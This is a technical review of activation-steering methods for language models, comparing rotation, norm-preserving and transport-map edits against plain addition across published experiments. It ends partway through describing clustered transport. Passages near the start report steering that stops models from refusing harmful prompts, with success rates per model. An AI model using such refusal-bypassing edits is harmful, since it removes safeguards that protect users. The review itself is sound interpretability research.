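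Most steering methods edit the residual stream before a normalization step that discards any change in the vector's length. Vu and Nguyen's Angular Steering edits the vector after normalization, at every attention and MLP step in the model, so any extra length would go straight into the next computation. Preserving the norm is therefore a more natural precaution in Angular Steering than in a residual-stream edit, and evidence about one kind of edit doesn't transfer directly to the other.

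Vu and Nguyen compared rotation with a tuned addition baseline. In tests of whether steering stops a model from refusing, one classifier gave addition and rotation the same success rate on each of the six models, from 62.5% on Gemma 2 9B to 87.5% on Qwen2.5 7B. Under a second classifier, they differed by at most two of the 104 prompts. This close agreement is unsurprising because every method in this comparison worked within the plane that contains the activation and the steering direction, where addition and rotation can reach the same directions. The advantage they claim for rotation here is easier tuning.

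They didn't report fluency or general ability for the tuned addition. Their perplexity comparison instead sets two planes of rotation against each other, the fixed plane of $b_1$ and $b_2$ and the plane through each activation and the steering direction. They swept the angle around the full circle in both and scored the output with the unsteered model:

| Model | Unsteered | Fixed plane: mean (highest) | Activation's own plane: mean (highest) |
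|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.6 | 2.1 (2.7) | 4.8 (33.5) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 15.0 | 8.8 (17.2) | 3.7 (33.7) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.9 | 9.4 (15.7) | 15.3 (62.2) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.2 | 2.2 (2.3) | 8.3 (35.1) |

Vu and Nguyen take the spikes in the last column as a weakness of existing methods, since addition also moves activations within that plane. But addition can reach only half of the circle, so half of the sweep tests edits that it can't make. Addition changes the component along the steering direction and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, whereas a rotation past 180° reverses the rest, including everything the activation carries about the context. The edits also differ in size, because a rotation within the fixed plane moves only part of each activation. The table shows that rotating a small part of an activation is safer than rotating all of it, but not how much damage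 addition does at a useful strength.

With the adaptive variant, accuracy on general-ability benchmarks of 100 questions each stayed near the unsteered level at most rotation angles. The exception was Qwen2.5 3B, which lost accuracy on every benchmark at about a third of the angles. Without the adaptive variant's gate, both 3-billion-parameter models wrote incoherent text over a wide range of angles, sometimes in the wrong language. The gate brought perplexity back toward the unsteered level. Because both variants preserve the norm, the reduction in damage came from the gate.

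### Selective Steering and its claim about the norm

Dang and Ngo argue that Angular Steering's formula above appears to preserve the norm of the activations but distorts it, and that this distortion explains why small models collapse. Their replacement uses the same plane but rotates the in-plane part *by* the angle $\theta$, whereas Angular Steering rotates it *to* the angle $\theta$.

The claim is mistaken. The formula splits the activation into a part outside the plane, which it leaves alone, and a part inside the plane, which it replaces with a vector of equal length. The two parts are at right angles, so

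$$\lVert h_{\text{new}}\rVert^2 = \lVert h - Ph\rVert^2 + \lVert Ph\rVert^2 = \lVert h\rVert^2$$

for every angle. Dang and Ngo's proof considers $\theta = 0$, where they expect no change, and shows that the formula does change the activation. That is true. An in-plane part of $(3, 4)$ becomes $(5, 0)$. The proof then concludes that the length must have changed as well, but both vectors have length 5.

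Angular Steering and Selective Steering do differ in how they treat variation between tokens. Suppose two activations have in-plane angles of 30° and 150°, and $\theta$ is 200°. Angular Steering moves both to 200°, which erases the difference between them. Selective Steering moves them to 230° and 350°, so they stay 120° apart. Keeping such differences might well harm the text less, but that is a separate hypothesis from the one about norm preservation.

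The paper's ablation can't isolate the effect of preserving the norm either. Dang and Ngo applied both formulas at the same layers with the same value of $\theta$. On Qwen2.5 3B, their formula succeeded on 85% of the prompts and the Angular Steering formula on none. However, they had chosen $\theta$ for its success with their own formula, and the same value has a different meaning in the Angular Steering formula. With the latter, the models still refused at least 97% of the time, which suggests a wrong angle more than a disrupted model. Dang and Ngo also didn't measure fluency in the ablation, so it provides no evidence about damage.

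A second ablation, on the choice of layers, is more informative. Every condition used the norm-preserving rotation. Rotating at all layers of Qwen2.5 3B succeeded on 55% of the prompts, while rotating only at the selected layers succeeded on 85%. The angle again suited the selected layers best, so the size of the gap is uncertain. One classifier rated nearly all of the all-layer output as harmful, while the others rated far less of it as harmful. Dang and Ngo looked at the text and found that this classifier was flagging incoherent and repetitive output as unsafe.

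Their main comparison does contain useful evidence about damage, once one sees that all three rotations in it preserve the norm. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, with each method at its most successful angle:

| Model | Unsteered | Angular Steering | Adaptive Angular Steering | Selective Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85% | 64% | 88% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 88% | 0% | 85% | 88% |
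| Gemma 2 2B | 70% | 0% | 8% | 69% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93% | 0% | 93% | 93% |

All three edits preserve the norm, but their results range from complete collapse to no visible loss. Skipping some tokens prevents the collapse in three of the four models, and skipping some layers prevents it in all four. Selective Steering also changed the behavior at least as much as the adaptive variant on each of these models, so it didn't preserve accuracy by steering less. However, it produced more repetition on Llama 3.1 8B, where an average of 10.7% of its four-token sequences were repeats across all angles, against 6.5% for the adaptive variant.

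In the same experiments, addition scored at or near zero on every benchmark on both Gemma models and, according to two of the three classifiers, never changed the behavior. Dang and Ngo don't describe how they chose its strength, and there is good reason to doubt this baseline. Vu and Nguyen had used tuned addition on the same Gemma 2 9B and succeeded on 62.5% of a similar set of prompts. Dang and Ngo's figures for addition also match those for standard Angular Steering to four decimal places on all four measures of steering success for all eight models. Two different edits, each run with its own settings, would almost never produce identical figures. The comparison therefore supports Selective Steering over the earlier rotations, but it isn't evidence that rotation is better than addition.

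### Spherical Steering and its gate

Spherical Steering has no fixed plane. You and colleagues scale the difference of means to length 1, giving the steering direction $s$, and measure the angle $\theta$ between $s$ and the activation. They then move the activation a fraction $t$ of the way along the shortest arc:

$$h \leftarrow \lVert h\rVert\left(\frac{\sin((1-t)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert} + \frac{\sin(t\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,s\right)$$

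At $t = 0$ nothing happens, and at $t = 1$ the activation points straight along $s$. The user doesn't set $t$ directly. A gate computes it for each token from the cosine $c$ between the activation and $s$. You and colleagues define the gate through a probability distribution on the sphere, but with two opposite poles it simplifies to

$$\delta = -\tanh(\kappa c), \qquad t = \alpha\,\frac{\delta - \beta}{1-\beta} \ \text{ if } \delta > \beta, \text{ and } t = 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

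Here $\alpha$ limits the strength, $\beta$ sets how readily the gate opens, and $\kappa$ sets how sharply it responds. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) used $\kappa = 20$ and $\beta = -0.15$, which make the gate very sharp. With $\alpha = 0.5$, three activations that start at cosines of 0.05, 0 and −0.05 end at 0.05, 0.10 and 0.56. The activation that pointed slightly away from the wanted behavior ends up by far the closest to it, while the one that pointed slightly toward it stays where it was. Adding the same vector to activations of equal length would keep their cosines in the original order. A comparison of Spherical Steering with addition therefore tests this redistribution at least as much as it tests norm preservation.

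You and colleagues included contrastive activation addition among their baselines and tuned each method's settings separately. Their main test was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In the open-ended version, one model judges whether each answer is true and another judges whether it is informative. The main score is the share of answers judged true multiplied by the share judged informative.

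| Model and method | Multiple choice | True | Informative | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, unsteered | 38.2 | 82.3 | 58.6 | 48.2 |
| with addition | 40.5 | 84.6 | 58.7 | 49.7 |
| with Spherical Steering | 53.2 | 82.1 | 66.6 | 54.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, unsteered | 39.2 | 83.7 | 88.9 | 74.4 |
| with addition | 43.2 | 99.0 | 68.6 | 68.0 |
| with Spherical Steering | 51.6 | 88.0 | 88.4 | 77.8 |

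This is a strong result for the method. Its multiple-choice score is 8 to 13 points higher than that of tuned addition, and its open-ended answers score higher too. The paper's claim that addition consistently degrades the open-ended answers is too strong, since addition slightly improved them on Llama. On Qwen, addition lowered the product but made nearly every answer true. A model can avoid false statements by replying "I have no comment", which is not useful, and You and colleagues show a case of this. Excessive caution does make a model less helpful to users, but it is a different failure from broken text, and neither judge measures fluency.

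You et al. also report gains on MMLU. Other papers use MMLU to check for damage, but You et al. treat it as one more task that steering should improve, so their result isn't an independent check.

It is unclear how much of the gain comes from the gate. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* used the gated rotation to compare steering directions, and matched the strength of the edit on neutral sentences. On the test texts, however, the gate opened more for some directions than for others, so those directions received a larger edit. The paper warns that its comparison of how well the directions steer therefore mixes the effect of the rotation's geometry with the effect of the gate. It did not test an ungated rotation, which would have separated the two.

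### Direction and length tested separately

Aparin and Gaintseva remove the gates, the layer selection and the differences in direction. They compare six edits that share one mean-difference direction and one layer:

| Edit | Keeps the norm | Gives every token the same cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary addition | no | no |
| Addition, then rescaling to the old norm | yes | no |
| Addition matched to a target cosine, token by token | no | yes |
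| Rotation to a target cosine | yes | yes |
| Rotation by a fixed angle | yes | no |
| Rotation to a target cosine, with the norm multiplied by $\beta$ | only at $\beta = 1$ | yes |

They ran these on seven models, from Llama 3.2 1B to Llama 3.1 70B, and on four datasets: TruthfulQA, two collections of reviews for positive sentiment, and online comments for toxicity.

To find where a model stores such concepts, they first trained three linear classifiers to detect the concept for each model and dataset, one on the full activation, one on the activation scaled to length 1, and one on the length alone. On one sentiment dataset, the accuracies for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were 92.5%, 92.4% and 53.4%. The pattern was the same throughout, with length alone close to chance, even for Gemma 2 9B, whose activations vary far more in length. So a method can steer by direction alone and lose almost nothing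 of the concept. Length may still matter to the rest of the text, because later layers can depend on a quantity that doesn't encode sentiment.

The most direct test of the case against addition compares ordinary addition with addition followed by rescaling to the original norm. The resulting vectors differ only in length. Aparin and Gaintseva found that the two methods had similar task scores and perplexities at every strength they tried. Restoring the norm takes little compute, but it had no clear benefit in these experiments.

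When addition is matched to rotation at a target cosine, the resulting activations also point the same way and differ only in length. The two methods performed alike at low cosines. At high cosines, keeping the norm through rotation raised perplexity much more than addition did and lowered MMLU scores more, while the effect on the task was similar on average.

To confirm that length was responsible, Aparin and Gaintseva rotated to a fixed cosine and then multiplied the norm by a factor between 0.9 and 1.2. The table compares strict rotation with the version that multiplies the norm by 1.2. Task scores are given as changes in percentage points, and perplexity on fixed text as a multiple of the unsteered value.

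| Target cosine | Task score, norm kept | Task score, norm × 1.2 | Perplexity, norm kept | Perplexity, norm × 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +1.6 | +0.8 | 1.10 | 1.12 |
| 0.3 | +6.0 | +6.0 | 1.71 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | +6.7 | +7.3 | 7.98 | 6.21 |
| 0.7 | +3.5 | +4.8 | 151.8 | 83.5 |

At a cosine of 0.7, the longer vector cut perplexity by a factor of 1.8, and it had the lowest perplexity in every case tested. The paper reports 70 cases, although seven models, four datasets and two folds make 56. Shortening the vector to 0.9 of its length raised perplexity to 262.5 times the unsteered value. The 70-billion-parameter model was more sensitive than average, with perplexity at 453 times the unsteered value when the norm was kept and 282 times with the longer vector.

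Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that the norm limits how much an activation can hold. If an activation starts perpendicular to the steering direction, rotating it to a cosine of 0.7 at constant length shrinks everything unrelated to that direction to 71% of its original size, while addition leaves it unchanged. But this can't be the whole explanation, because normalization makes the two vectors nearly identical before the next layer uses them. The difference must arise in the residual stream, where addition leaves a longer vector. If strong steering makes the later layers produce bad output, the extra length would dilute it. That would fit the data, though the experiment doesn't test it.

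The two comparisons of length seem to conflict, because length hardly matters when all tokens receive the same added vector but matters a great deal when every token must reach the same cosine. The first token of a text may explain the difference. In Llama and Qwen models, its activation tends to be extremely long, and other tokens attend to it regardless of its content. Suppose an ordinary token has norm 20 and the first has norm 1,000, both at right angles to the steering direction. Adding a vector of length 19.6 brings the ordinary token to a cosine of 0.7 but turns the first by only about 1°. Methods with a per-token target turn both by 44°. Rotation by a fixed angle also moves such long activations a long way, and it too raised perplexity much more than rescaled addition did, although both keep the norm. Aparin and Gaintseva attribute that gap to how the edit is spread over tokens, without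 singling out the first. Leaving the first token unedited would be an easy way to test whether it is responsible.

A further experiment bears on the choice of plane. Starting from the rotated activation, Aparin and Gaintseva shifted the remainder of the vector by 0.2 radians, about 11°, while holding both the cosine and the norm fixed. Perplexity rose by about 22%, and by more when the shift followed directions in which activations naturally vary. At a given cosine, then, it pays to leave the rest of the activation pointing where it was. Addition does this automatically. Angular Steering does not, because its second axis is the same for every activation. (They didn't test that particular axis, so its cost could be smaller.)

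These experiments test simple behaviors at one layer per model, three quarters of the way through, with one random seed and two folds of the data. A different layer could change how the methods compare, since an earlier edit passes through more of the network. The MMLU check uses 300 questions, so an accuracy near 65% has a standard error of almost 3 points. That is precise enough to detect the large losses at high cosines but not small differences between methods at lower cosines.

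### The strengths at which rotation wins

At a cosine of about 0.3 or below, length makes little difference, as expected from the geometry of matched edits. Most of the benefit in Aparin and Gaintseva's averages also comes in this range. Rotating to 0.3 gained 6.0 points on the task and raised perplexity by 71%. Rotating further to 0.5 added less than a point and multiplied perplexity by another 4.7. At 0.7 the gain had shrunk by about half and the model could not produce usable text, with or without the longer vector. The factor of 1.8 therefore comes from a setting that nobody would choose for these behaviors.

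At a steering level of around 0.5, there is a case for rotation if the target behavior matters more than text quality. Aparin and Gaintseva report that rotation to a target cosine reached the highest task score of the methods they compared at that level. However, it already raised perplexity more than the same rotation with a longer vector. Someone who needs this much steering would do better to keep the per-token target and let the norm grow.

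Outside that experiment, *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) comes closest to a controlled result in favor of rotation. It presents a method for making models safer against several categories of harmful prompt, and compares the method's rotation with a matched additive update that lets the norm change. The rotation scored higher on the paper's measure of safety, which suggests that preserving the norm can make an edit more effective in some settings. The result is weaker evidence that rotation does less damage, because a plot of the activations shows that both versions leave the activations of harmless prompts largely in place.

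## Affine and per-coordinate transport maps against addition

Affine matching adjusts the spread of the activations to match the target set, while addition leaves it unchanged. How much this matters depends on how different the source and target spreads are. Suppose one coordinate has mean 0 and standard deviation 2 in the source texts, and mean 3 and standard deviation 1 in the target texts. Addition sends $x$ to $x + 3$, so 4 becomes 7. The affine map sends $x$ to $3 + \tfrac{1}{2}x$, so 4 becomes 5.

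If both distributions are normal, addition leaves 32% of the values more than two target standard deviations from the target mean. The affine map leaves 5%, the same share as in the target texts. But it moves the values slightly further, with an average squared displacement of 10, compared with 9 for addition.

The affine map has this advantage only when the target is narrower than the source. If the two standard deviations are swapped, addition leaves the values bunched inside the target's range, while the affine map doubles every deviation from the mean. An unusual source value of 4 then becomes 7 under addition, two standard deviations from the target mean, and 11 under the affine map, four standard deviations away. According to Rodríguez and colleagues, the source is typically narrower when the aim is to suppress a behavior such as toxicity, so their method leaves values outside the fitted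 range unedited.

### Less toxicity at a higher perplexity

In 2024, Singh and colleagues compared a mean shift with the covariance-matching map on classification and text generation. In the classification task, a model turned short biographies into vectors, and a classifier predicted each person's profession from the vector. To make the classifier equally accurate for men and women, they moved the vectors of male biographies toward those of female ones and trained the classifier on the result. They then measured the gap between men and women in the share of people whose profession it identified correctly. On vectors from Llama 2 7B, the typical gap over 28 professions was 0.143 without an edit, 0.139 after a mean shift and 0.085 after covariance matching. Accuracy was 78.6%, 79.7% and 78.3%, respectively. The ordering was the same for BERT and GPT-2, but in a similar test with two dialects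 of English, the two edits reduced bias about equally.

These results provide little evidence about damage to text, because the classifier was trained on the edited vectors and could adapt to them. A language model steered during generation cannot adapt this way. To test steering during generation, Singh and colleagues edited the last hidden state of GPT-2 large at every token where it was closer to the toxic mean than to the non-toxic mean. They generated 25 short continuations for each of 10,000 prompts and measured perplexity with the larger GPT-2 XL.

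| Edit | Average of the highest toxicity per prompt | Share rated toxic | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | 25% | 24.7 |
| Mean shift | 0.33 | 16% | 28.0 |
| Mean and covariance | 0.29 | 9% | 30.7 |

Covariance matching removed more toxicity than the mean shift but also raised perplexity more. For each percentage point of toxicity removed, perplexity rose by 0.37 points with the mean shift and 0.38 with covariance matching. The two results could therefore lie on one trade-off curve, with covariance matching just a stronger edit. A mean shift with a larger coefficient would have tested this, but each edit was tested at only one strength.

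The experiment also can't test whether unusual activations disturb later layers, because no layers follow the last hidden state. Any harm from an unusual activation there comes through the conversion into word probabilities.

### Mean-AcT and Linear-AcT

Rodríguez and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison. Mean-AcT is their per-coordinate map, Linear-AcT, with the stretching factor fixed at 1, so it is addition of the mean difference. Both methods edit many layers, and both fit them in order:

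1. Record the activations of the source and target texts at the first layer and fit the map there.
2. Run the texts again with that map in place, and record the activations at the next layer.
3. Fit the next map to these new activations, and continue to the last layer.

If each map were fitted to the unedited model, it would be designed to remove the whole difference between source and target, even where an earlier edit had already removed part of it. Rodríguez and colleagues found that steering is more effective when the maps are fitted in order, each with the earlier edits in place. Both methods do this, so comparing them isolates the effect of the stretching.

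The table gives their results at full strength, with changes relative to the unsteered model. The unsteered models wrote toxic continuations 4.17% and 5.80% of the time. The truthfulness score is the share of TruthfulQA questions on which the model gives the correct option the highest probability.

| | Gemma 2 2B, Mean-AcT | Gemma 2 2B, Linear-AcT | Llama 3 8B, Mean-AcT | Llama 3 8B, Linear-AcT |
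|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic continuations | 0.54% | 0.56% | 1.38% | 1.35% |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia | +0.23 | +0.81 | +0.49 | +0.49 |
| Perplexity of the output | +0.90 | +1.31 | +0.68 | +0.60 |
| MMLU, steered against toxicity | −1.5 | −1.8 | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| Truthfulness | +4.0 | +5.0 | +7.4 | +7.8 |
| MMLU, steered toward truth | −1.3 | −1.6 | −0.5 | −0.6 |

Linear-AcT and addition steer equally well on toxicity, so their side effects are directly comparable. Linear-AcT does more damage on Gemma and about the same on Llama. On truthfulness, it gains up to a point more than addition but loses slightly more on MMLU. These results don't support the claim that matching the spread of activations makes an edit less damaging. If the toxic activations vary less than the non-toxic ones, the map would stretch deviations from the mean, which could explain the higher perplexity on Gemma, but the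 experiment doesn't establish the cause.

The same paper reports that activation addition from a single pair of prompts reduced toxicity on Gemma only from 4.17% to 3.96%. Linear-AcT does far better than this baseline, but so does Mean-AcT, which matches Linear-AcT even though, like activation addition, it only adds a vector. Unlike the baseline, Mean-AcT averages over many sentences and all their tokens, edits many layers, and fits those layers in order. The improvement must come from some combination of these differences. When Linear-AcT beats addition at one layer, it is therefore worth checking whether Mean-AcT would too.

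Stretching did make the strength easier to choose. Rodríguez and colleagues steered Gemma toward seven everyday concepts, such as clouds and football. Linear-AcT worked best at a strength of about 1, the value expected from theory, and put the concept into a median of 87% of texts. Mean-AcT peaked at about 2.5. ITI-C, which adds a vector taken from a linear classifier, reached a similar rate at a similar perplexity, but only at a strength of about 5. Linear-AcT therefore removes the need to search for a strength, but a tuned addition could match its result.

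### LinEAS and the cost of full strength

LinEAS is a successor to Linear-AcT that fits the maps of all layers together. Each coordinate still gets one factor and one shift. LinEAS chooses these by gradient descent to bring the sorted edited values as close as possible to the sorted target values at every layer, with a penalty that limits the number and size of the edits. In *Steering by Influence*, Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026) ran both methods at full strength on two small models. In the table, the first three columns of numbers give the percentage of texts with the induced concept or with toxic content, and the last three give MMLU accuracy.

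| Task and model | Unsteered | Linear-AcT | LinEAS | MMLU, unsteered | MMLU, Linear-AcT | MMLU, LinEAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induce a concept, Gemma 2 2B | 1.8 | 70.8 | 54.4 | 54.9 | 46.6 | 49.9 |
| Induce a concept, Llama 3.2 3B | 3.5 | 25.1 | 28.7 | 55.7 | 43.1 | 49.7 |
| Reduce toxicity, Gemma 2 2B | 34.4 | 8.3 | 9.5 | 55.0 | 52.4 | 52.0 |
| Reduce toxicity, Llama 3.2 3B | 26.8 | 25.7 | 10.1 | 56.2 | 51.7 | 55.4 |

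On Llama, LinEAS steered more and lost less accuracy in both tasks, so it is the better method for that model. On Gemma, it induced concepts less often and did less damage, but the damage may have been lower only because the edit was weaker. The two methods were nearly equal on Gemma's toxicity.

Inducing a concept also damaged the model's output much more than suppressing one. With Linear-AcT at full strength, Gemma's MMLU score fell by 8 points and its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 32 to 91. Full strength, a setting of 1, is clearly not safe for every purpose, and the small losses that Rodríguez and colleagues reported came from experiments on toxicity and truthfulness. In Dixon and colleagues' tests, leaving the first and last layers unedited reduced the damage considerably but also weakened the steering.

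Dixon and colleagues didn't test plain addition, so their results don't show whether it would have damaged the output less. Their main experiment does show how much the results depend on the examples used to fit a map. They estimated how strongly each example contributes to the concept by approximating how the model would change if it had trained more on that example. They then fitted the same kind of map with more weight on the stronger examples.

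With LinEAS, the weighting cut Gemma's toxicity from 9.5% to 1.8% and left MMLU accuracy at 52.0%. With Linear-AcT used to induce concepts, Gemma included the concept about as often as before, but its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 91 to 1,010 and its MMLU accuracy fell to 26.7%, close to guessing.

The stretching factor may explain the collapse. If a few target examples carry nearly all the weight, the target has almost no spread. The map then shrinks each coordinate toward a constant and erases most of the activation's information about the context. Addition fitted to the same examples would use a noisier direction, but it would preserve the differences between activations.

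### Knowledge editing, where matching the spread helped

The strongest result in favor of covariance matching comes from a different task, replacing one fact in a model with another. *SAKE* (Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues, 2025) does this with steering. For each fact, it generates about 100 paraphrases of a prompt that the model should complete with the new answer. It records the last hidden state at the end of each prompt, without and with an added instruction that makes the model give the new answer. It then fits the full affine map from the activations without the instruction to those with it. A gate applies the map only when a prompt is close enough to the stored examples.

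For the ablation, Scialanga and colleagues kept the examples and the gate, and replaced the map with a shift by the mean difference. They scored both versions on five measures, each the percentage of prompts that the edited model answers correctly:

- *Accuracy* uses the original prompt for the edited fact.
- *Generality* uses paraphrases of it.
- *Compositionality I* asks for something that follows from the new fact. After an edit to the name of the US president, for example, the prompt might ask for the president's son.
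- *Compositionality II* describes the subject instead of naming it, such as "the founder of Paisley Park Records" for Prince.
- *Subject aliasing* uses another name for the subject.

| Measure | GPT-2-XL, mean shift | GPT-2-XL, affine map | Llama 2 7B, mean shift | Llama 2 7B, affine map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85.1 | 97.0 | 91.1 | 97.7 |
| Generality | 35.5 | 84.9 | 40.7 | 82.0 |
| Compositionality I | 47.9 | 50.0 | 20.8 | 44.3 |
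| Compositionality II | 32.1 | 33.3 | 20.6 | 27.6 |
| Subject aliasing | 52.7 | 54.6 | 50.2 | 53.3 |

The map more than doubled the success rate on paraphrases in both models and on Compositionality I in Llama 2 (from 20.79 to 44.32). In GPT-2-XL, the last three measures improved by only one or two points.

A target distribution with a narrow spread would explain the large gains. Every paraphrase has to end in the same answer, so the wording should matter less after the edit than before. If the model gives the new answer whenever the edited value of the coordinate from the start of this section is above 0, addition leaves about 7% of the source values too low, while the affine map leaves about 0.1%. Addition raises the average above 0 but keeps the spread, so the values that started lowest stay below 0.

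This task differs from ordinary steering, which limits how far the result generalizes. When steering toward a topic or a personality, there is no single correct next word, and a good answer should still depend on the prompt. A map that pulls activations together could therefore help with facts but make open-ended text monotonous. Scialanga and colleagues didn't measure fluency. They also tested the shift at only one strength, so a larger coefficient might have closed part of the gap.

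### How many examples a covariance estimate needs

Llama 2 7B has 4,096 numbers per activation. A hundred examples can vary in at most 99 directions, so the sample shows no variation at all in the other 3,997. The affine map has to divide by the source spread, which is impossible where that spread is zero. The usual remedy adds a small constant $\rho$ to every variance. In a direction where the source has variance $\sigma_-^2$ and the target $\sigma_+^2$, the stretching factor then becomes

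$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_+^2 + \rho}{\sigma_-^2 + \rho}}$$

if the two covariance matrices have the same principal directions. Where neither sample varies, the factor is 1 and the map only adds the mean difference. A very large $\rho$ makes the factor 1 everywhere, which turns the whole map into addition.

A small $\rho$ is riskier. If the source sample has no variance in some direction and the target sample has variance 1 there, $\rho = 0.01$ multiplies a new prompt's deviation in that direction by 10, whereas $\rho = 0.5$ multiplies it by only 1.7. Two small samples can differ this way by chance, even if they come from the same distribution. Scialanga and colleagues used 0.01 for GPT-2-XL and 0.5 for Llama 2, so their map for Llama 2 was a compromise between covariance matching and addition.

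How they handled small samples may also explain the weak gains on GPT-2-XL. For the tests of composition and aliases, they used only 10 logical implications per fact on that model, compared with about 50 on Llama 2, and added randomly perturbed copies of the activations. Random noise adds similar variance to both sets, which works like a larger $\rho$ and pushes the map toward addition. On the paraphrase test, where they added no such copies, GPT-2-XL gained as much as Llama 2.

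Estimating the full covariance accurately would take far more data. If all 4,096 true variances were 1, the estimated variances along the principal directions would still range from roughly 0.47 to 1.73 with ten examples per coordinate, or about 41,000 in total. A regularized map can work with much smaller samples on a narrow task. Scialanga and colleagues reached 92% accuracy and 84% generality with 50 paraphrases per fact.

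The per-coordinate map avoids most of this problem. The standard error of one coordinate's spread is about 13% with 32 examples and under 3% with 700. When Dixon and colleagues fitted Linear-AcT to 32 and then 1,024 pairs from TruthfulQA, the average probability given to true answers barely changed, from 39.6% to 40.0% on Gemma and from 44.8% to 44.7% on Llama.

The tradeoff between a steering function's flexibility and the amount of data it needs may be general. The survey *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a toy experiment by Krasheninnikov and Krueger in which steering functions with more parameters could perform better but needed more data to do so.

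### A better direction instead of a better map

Covariance can also help to choose a vector for addition. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) begin by observing that a mean difference also captures any other differences between the two sets of texts. If the examples of one concept are mostly about cooking, the vector will point partly toward cooking, and steering will push the output toward both the concept and cooking.

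Their method, CCS, uses texts for many concepts at once. Write $\mu_t$ for the mean activation of the target concept and $\mu_G$ for the average of all the concept means. The scatter matrix $S_c$ records how the activations of concept $c$ vary around $\mu_G$. CCS then forms

$$A_t = S_t - \frac{r}{n}\sum_{c \ne t} S_c, \qquad v = W W^\top(\mu_t - \mu_G)$$

where $n$ is the number of other concepts and $r$ sets how heavily they count. The columns of $W$ are the $k$ leading eigenvectors of $A_t$, the directions in which the target varies most in comparison with the other concepts. The second formula keeps the part of the mean difference that lies in those directions and discards the rest. The edit itself remains addition at one layer, with a strength proportional to each token's norm. CCS never divides by a covariance, so it avoids the unstable factors described above, although Xenos and colleagues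 warn that very small samples still make the scatter matrices unreliable.

To test whether CCS removes an unwanted topic, one experiment used a training set in which about 90% of the examples came from one topic. The unfiltered direction's score fell by 46%, compared with 12% for CCS. Its cosine with the topic was 0.85, compared with 0.07 for CCS.

Xenos and colleagues then compared CCS with six steering methods on three models and four kinds of behavior. CCS scored highest in all 12 settings. The table shows some of these settings. AxBench scores run from 0 to 2 and the rest from 0 to 100. The personality and emotion scores are the strongest expression each method achieved while fluency and relevance both stayed at or above 85.

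| Behavior and model | Mean difference | Linear-AcT | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| AxBench concepts, Gemma 2 9B | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| TruthfulQA, Gemma 2 9B | 84.8 | 81.6 | 92.2 |
| Personality, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2 | 82.9 | 83.1 |
| Personality, Qwen3 8B | 77.2 | 81.6 | 86.3 |
| Personality, Gemma 2 9B | 77.2 | 76.7 | 82.4 |
| Emotion, Qwen3 8B | 61.9 | 50.9 | 80.1 |
| Emotion, Gemma 2 9B | 78.9 | 51.6 | 89.4 |

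Linear-AcT came close to CCS on personality, but it edited several layers while CCS edited one. CCS and the mean-difference baseline edit the same layer in the same way, so their scores differ because of the direction. On AxBench, CCS scored 75% to 151% higher than the mean difference. Filtering the mean difference through CCS's subspace alone raised its score by 0.28 to 0.36 points.

CCS had more hyperparameters to tune than most of the other methods. Xenos and colleagues chose $k$ and $r$ separately for each concept by cross-validation. They chose every method's strength by its best score, without held-out data. With $k$ and $r$ fixed at common values, CCS still beat every other method in 10 of the 12 settings, so tuning them doesn't explain most of its lead. CCS also needs examples of other concepts, though five to ten of them supplied most of the benefit.

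The advantage is smaller for users who can accept very little damage. When Xenos and colleagues plotted AxBench concept scores against fluency, CCS expressed the concept more strongly than Linear-AcT over most of the range, but Linear-AcT was ahead in a narrow band at the highest fluency. On personality, raising the minimum for fluency and relevance from 85 to 90 reduced CCS's average gain over the unsteered model from 29% to 17%, while Linear-AcT gained 25%. (On Gemma, Linear-AcT had no acceptable setting for one of the five traits, so its average omits that trait.)

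A test with 20-turn conversations is more favorable to Linear-AcT. Under mean-difference addition, the share of Qwen3 8B's replies that were at least passably fluent dropped from 65% at the start to 13% by the end, because the model got stuck in loops. Under Linear-AcT, the share went from 83% to 76%, with the concept present slightly more often. A single-turn test would have missed most of this difference. But CCS, which also steers by addition, went from 98% to 83% and expressed the concept in nearly every reply, so a transport map isn't necessary to avoid the breakdown. The test covered five concepts and 30 conversations per method.

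For topics, emotions and personality, estimating the direction better has helped more than changing the shape of the map. Adding a stretching factor to Mean-AcT left toxicity unchanged and raised truthfulness by at most a point, whereas filtering the direction improved mean-difference steering by more than half on AxBench. The tasks and models differ, so the sizes of these effects aren't strictly comparable. The knowledge-editing result favors changing the map, but the goal there was to make many prompts produce one answer, which suits a map that reduces spread. None of these papers combined a CCS direction with a map that also matches the covariance, so they don't show whether the map would add anything once the direction is better estimated.

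## Clustered transport maps and the test of equivalence with addition

Linear-AcT and the full affine map reshape the whole cloud of activations with one formula. Clustered transport instead adds a vector that depends on where the activation lies. Abdullaev and colleagues call their version CHaRS and build it in four steps:

1. Collect source activations (to steer away from) and target activations (to steer toward). Split each set into $K$ clusters of nearby points. Write $a_i$ for the average of source cluster $i$ and $p_i$ for its share of the source activations, and write $b_j$ and $q_j$ for the same quantities in the target set.
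2. Pair the clusters with a transport plan. Its entry $P_{ij}$ is the share of all activations that should go from source cluster $i$ to target cluster $j$, so its rows sum to $p_i$ and its columns to $q_j$. Among all such plans, take the one that minimizes

$$\sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,\lVert a_i - b_j\rVert^2 + \varepsilon\sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\log P_{ij}$$

3. Give each source cluster a displacement, from its own average to the average of the target clusters it goes to:

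$$D_i = \frac{1}{p_i}\sum_j P_{ij}\,b_j - a_i$$

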